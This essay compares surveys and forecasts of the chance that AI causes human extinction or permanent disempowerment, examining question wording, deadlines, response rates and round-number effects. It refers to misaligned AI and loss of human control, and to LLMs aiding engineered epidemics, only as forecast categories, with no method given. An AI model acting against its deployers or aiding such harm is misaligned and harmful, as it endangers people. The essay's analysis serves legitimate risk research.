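After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ about 170-fold, while the tournament's two medians for extinction differed eightfold, but the institute had chosen these people because they disagreed. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million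 people alive or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars a year. Like the Oxford survey, this definition leaves out a future in which an AI rules over a large and prosperous population.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked about two levels of harm in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a new set of questions every few weeks or months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth set, gives their estimates of the chance that a catastrophe from any source kills more than 10% of the world's people, the chance that AI directly causes one on that scale, and the chance of a smaller event in which AI does harm. The word "directly" makes it somewhat clearer which deaths count as caused by AI, since a war that AI made more likely would presumably not qualify. It also makes the question narrower than the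 Oxford survey's, for which the Oxford report says only "killed by".

### A million deaths and fewer

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford survey's question about a million deaths from superintelligent AI. The tournament and Metaculus both use 10% of humanity as their lowest death toll, which is about 800 times higher. Other recent work covers disasters that would kill far fewer than a million people.

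*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kill at least 100,000. It reports forecasts from 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median respondent did not expect models to match the team until after 2030, but existing models already did so when the researchers tested them. Assuming safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the experts' estimate fell back to 0.4%.

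The experts' starting estimate of 0.3% a year would mean a chance of about 24% over 92 years. That is lower than the Oxford participants' estimate, which was 30% for an engineered pandemic that killed ten times as many people. At 1.5% a year, the chance would be about 75%, though nobody in the study was forecasting that far ahead. The Oxford survey would have counted the danger from AI in this study under engineered pandemics.

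Lawmakers have set even lower thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced AI model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The lowest threshold in the Oxford survey was one million deaths, 20,000 times California's figure.

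The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. The Oxford survey covered dangers that might destroy civilisation, whereas a law that applied only after a million deaths would come too late to prevent them. The lower thresholds also cover most of the events that could serve as warnings, which the Oxford question missed. An accident that killed 60 people, for example, would count under the Californian definition. If forecasters estimated the chance of such an accident as well as the chance of a catastrophe, their answers would show how likely they thought the accident was to happen without the catastrophe.

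## Later surveys that ask only about extinction or a similar outcome

The Oxford survey did not ask whether superintelligent AI would arrive by 2100, so a respondent's 5% estimate for extinction was the chance that it arrives by then multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone before 2100. Dividing 5% by the chance of arrival gives the second, a conditional probability.

| Chance that superintelligent AI arrives by 2100 | Chance of extinction if it does | Overall chance |
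|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 5% |

Several later surveys told people to assume that the AI exists. A person who thought its arrival only 25% likely and answered 5% in the Oxford survey would have to answer 20% in one of those surveys, four times as much, without having changed their mind. The Oxford survey also counted only extinctions by 2100, so an AI that arrived in 2095 would have only five years to cause one. The same person would therefore answer at least 20% in a survey with no deadline.

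### Two polls that separated arrival from harm

Nobody knows what chance of arrival the 2008 participants had in mind, but Sandberg and Bostrom asked a similar group about human-level AI three years later. Their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports an informal poll of 35 people, about four in ten of those attending another Oxford conference, this one on AI. Respondents gave dates for human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median respondent thought it had a 50% chance of existing by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. The chance by 2100 must lie between 50% and 90%, so by the table above, the 2008 figure would imply a 5.6% to 10% chance of extinction if superintelligence arrived. Superintelligence would come later than human-level AI, if it came at all, so the true range is probably a little higher. The poll also asked how good or bad the consequences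 would be, but later writers have mostly cited its dates.

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013 and published it as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, with a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Multiplying 90% by 75% gives roughly a two-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2105. If the Oxford participants had thought the same, their 5% estimate would have implied about a 7% chance given that superintelligence arrived.

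Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents gave the worst category 18% on average.

The 18% is more than double the 7%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 18% has no deadline and includes catastrophes that leave people alive. It is also a mean, so a few very high estimates can raise it, and it depends heavily on who answered.

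| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two Oxford conferences on human-level AI | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |

People who had attended a conference about human-level AI were three times as worried as the most-cited researchers. The 2008 participants are more like the conference attendees, since they had also chosen to attend their conference.

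### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series, with four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. This avoids the selection bias of polling attendees at a conference on risk, since people publish at these venues to report on machine learning.

In 2016 the group received 352 replies, a response rate of about 21%. It used the same five-way scale as Müller and Bostrom, with "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad outcome, and again told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The median for the worst category was 5%. In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 authors, and 738 (17%) replied. Its report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, again gives a median of 5%, and notes that Zhang and colleagues had got 2% from a similar but not identical question.

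The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 replies from authors at six venues, about 15% of those contacted (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The five-way question gave a median of 5% for a third time. The survey also included a more direct question, which AI Impacts had introduced in 2022. It asked how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It set no deadline and did not tell people to assume that any particular kind of AI would exist. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

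AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the direct question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more.

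AI Impacts' 2023 survey had more respondents than this one, although its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. According to the paper, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced AI, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate most of the systems that people argue about today.

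The share of researchers who replied has fallen from about 21% to 10% over the series. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Grace and colleagues checked for one such bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if 20% of researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, they would have to be about three times as likely to reply as the others for the survey to show 40%. Even with a bias that large, a fifth of the field would still see at least that much risk.

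The researchers also estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. These dates assume that science continues without major disruption (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

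Someone who comes to expect superintelligence sooner should give a higher answer to the Oxford question, which asked only about deaths before 2100. For instance, someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and who raises their estimate of its chance of arriving by 2100 from 50% to 80%, should raise their answer from 5% to 8%. Their answer to AI Impacts' direct question would hardly change, because that question covers all of the future.

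### People who work on AI risk

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was by then called, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Forty-four (38%) replied, and he published their answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results*.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. His questions did not mention extinction or set a deadline, and he did not ask people to assume that advanced AI would arrive.

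A commenter on the post found these figures notably higher than earlier ones, including the Oxford survey's. The commenter added that the Oxford participants were estimating only the chance of extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. Their 5% would fit with 20% only if they saw this as a quarter of the total danger, with the rest coming from later disasters, weaker systems or futures in which people survive. The commenter doubted that they did, given what researchers on global catastrophe tended to focus on around 2008. Other explanations in the thread are chance, people's tendency to give lower numbers publicly under their own names, and respondents being influenced by knowing that Bensinger was asking.

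A simpler explanation is that people choose to work on AI risk largely because they think it is high, whereas most of the Oxford speakers worked on something else.

Toby Ord's estimate is often quoted alongside these surveys, but it is one person's judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. He told 80,000 Hours that this figure combined about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century with about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

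Ord's breakdown allows a comparison with the Oxford figure that most of the surveys do not. An Oxford participant who shared his 50% for arrival and answered 5% for extinction would have thought extinction 10% likely given arrival, half of Ord's 20%. But Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including some that would leave people alive. If those made up half of his 20%, the two estimates would match.

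### The figures side by side

"Wider" in this table means that the outcome includes more than the death of everyone.

| Source | Assumes advanced AI arrives? | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford participants, 2008 | No | Extinction | 2100 | Median 5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Yes | Wider: existential catastrophe | None | Mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023, five-way question | Yes | Wider: "extremely bad", such as extinction | None | Median 5% each time |
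| AI Impacts, 2023, direct question | No | Wider: extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024, direct question | No | Wider: extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Ord, 2020 | No | Wider: existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021, too little safety research | No | Wider: drastic loss of future value | None | Median 20% |
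| Bensinger, 2021, AI not doing what its deployers intended | No | Wider: drastic loss of future value | None | Median 30% |

Only the Oxford figure is about extinction alone. The closest later equivalents are the extinction questions in the 2022 tournament, where the median estimates were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

### Why 5% keeps coming up

The median was 5% in Oxford in 2008 and in three surveys of machine-learning researchers over seven years. The matching medians do not necessarily show that the groups agreed, because they answered different questions. The Oxford question had a deadline, left the arrival of AI open and counted only extinction. The five-way question removed the deadline, assumed arrival and also allowed outcomes as bad as extinction. Each of these changes should raise the answer or leave it unchanged. Researchers who shared the Oxford participants'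 view of the danger should therefore have given a higher number, unless the participants thought that superintelligence was nearly certain to arrive by 2100 and that almost any catastrophe it caused would be an extinction before that date.

There was little agreement within the groups either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers to the direct question ranged from 0% to 70%. The median of 5% does not show this spread.

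People's preference for round numbers probably explains some of the repetition. When most people choose from 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and so on, the median can only jump between those values. It jumps from 5% to 10% when more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents did so in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. Portfolio gives the share in 2024 as 51% across three versions of the direct question. The median doubled that year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Likewise, the median could have stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 even if opinion changed a good deal.

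The best evidence on the effect of wording comes from the 2023 survey, which included four differently worded questions. According to AI Impacts, three had a median answer of 5% and one had a median of 10%. The question with the higher median asked about extinction or similar disempowerment caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems. This is one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Yet respondents gave this narrower event a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the broader one.

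The same thing had happened in 2022, when about 150 people answered each version. AI Impacts suggested that it could be noise, since different people had answered the two questions, or that a specific story had made the outcome seem more likely. The 2023 result is evidence against noise. About 660 people answered the narrower version, and if their answers were as spread out as the ones Kauk describes, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point between the two means, but the actual difference was about three. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to picture, so the difference may come from the availability heuristic, which Sandberg and Bostrom had suspected of affecting their own survey.

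A third version asked only about the next 100 years. Its median was 5%, the same as with no deadline, and its mean was slightly lower, at 14.4%. Someone who expects high-level machine intelligence by about 2047 might reasonably think that, if it is going to destroy humanity, it will do so within a century. Careful respondents would therefore have given similar answers with or without the deadline, as would those who overlooked it, so the result doesn't show whether respondents paid attention to the wording.

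The form of the answer also matters. In 2023, people who had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from good to bad, gave the worst one a mean of about 9%, while people asked directly about a similar outcome gave it a mean of 16.2%. The two outcomes differ slightly, and the five-way question assumed that the AI would exist, but that assumption should have raised the estimate. As with the Oxford list of causes, asking about only one danger probably makes it seem more likely.

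Portfolio cites a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main worry about AI in their own words, without a prompt. Only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict the surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more from day to day about something else.

Forecast dates depend on wording even more than probabilities of harm do. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to automate every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this 69-year gap as a sign of how much a question's framing can change the answer. The gap was still 56 years in 2024, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully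 explain it. It also affects the arithmetic at the start of this section. Under the task forecast, the chance of arrival by 2100 would be well above 50%, so the Oxford 5% would imply a risk below 10% given arrival. Under the occupation forecast, that chance would be a little below 50%, so the same 5% would imply a risk above 10%.

A different audience can change the answer far more than a different wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a public event at Harvard that used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' direct question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and they answered more than two years after AI Impacts' respondents, by ticking a range instead of writing a number. Their question also included an added phrase about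 AI development continuing "unimpeded". Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but the Oxford participants had also chosen to attend an event on catastrophe, and their median answer was 5%.

The later 5% figures do not confirm the Oxford one, because the surveys asked different questions and the answer format favours a few round values. They do show that many technically trained people who had not chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe also do not put the danger near zero, which the Oxford survey alone could not show.

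Survey answers may also repeat previously published figures. Kauk put AI Impacts' direct question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers had. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys, since 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts, forecasters or the like. People who have read that "experts say 5%" can also repeat that figure, and their answers then go into the next survey.

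### What one question leaves out

Two researchers could both put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 5% but disagree about smaller disasters. One might see a 6% chance that AI kills at least a billion people and an 8% chance that it kills at least a million, while the other puts these chances at 30% and 60%. A survey that asks only about extinction would record the same answer from both. The first thinks an AI disaster is unlikely but would probably cause extinction, while the second thinks one is likely but that humanity would probably survive it. They would probably want different government policies, since the second has far more reason to support spending on emergency services, stocks of medicine and ways to shut down systems that have already done harm.

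If the Oxford survey had asked only about extinction, it would not have produced its most interesting result, that respondents ranked superintelligent AI joint first with nanotech weapons as a cause of extinction but seventh of eight risks as a cause of at least a million deaths. Readers also couldn't have used the survey to examine whether respondents thought an AI disaster would leave survivors.

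Another difficulty with AI Impacts' direct question is that it combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who answers 10% might put 9% on people living comfortably under machines they cannot overrule and 1% on everyone dying, or the reverse. The median's rise from 5% to 10% in 2024 could have come entirely from people who had begun to think a peaceful loss of control more likely. A set of questions about rising death tolls, like Oxford's, would miss that outcome, so a survey covering both would have to ask about them separately.

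The five-way scale asks for the overall effect on humanity in the long run, so even a favourable answer can be compatible with a great many deaths. If an AI system killed two million people in 2060 and its successors then cured most diseases, a respondent could fairly call the overall effect "extremely good". In the Oxford survey, the same history would fall under the 10% estimate for at least a million deaths, provided that the system was superintelligent.

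Asking about several death tolls also lets researchers check whether a person's answers are consistent, because at least a billion deaths cannot be more likely than at least a million. AI Impacts found a similar inconsistency between its broad and narrow questions, but only by comparing answers from different people, so it cannot tell how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. Asking the same people both questions would show this, although some would notice the inconsistency and adjust their second answer.

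The AI Impacts surveys cover lesser harms, but through ratings of concern. In 2024, respondents rated possible effects of AI over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the easier spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% said the same of dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. These ratings cannot be converted into probabilities of smaller death tolls. A researcher might be extremely concerned about an engineered virus because an attack seems likely, or because one unlikely attack could kill a hundred million people.
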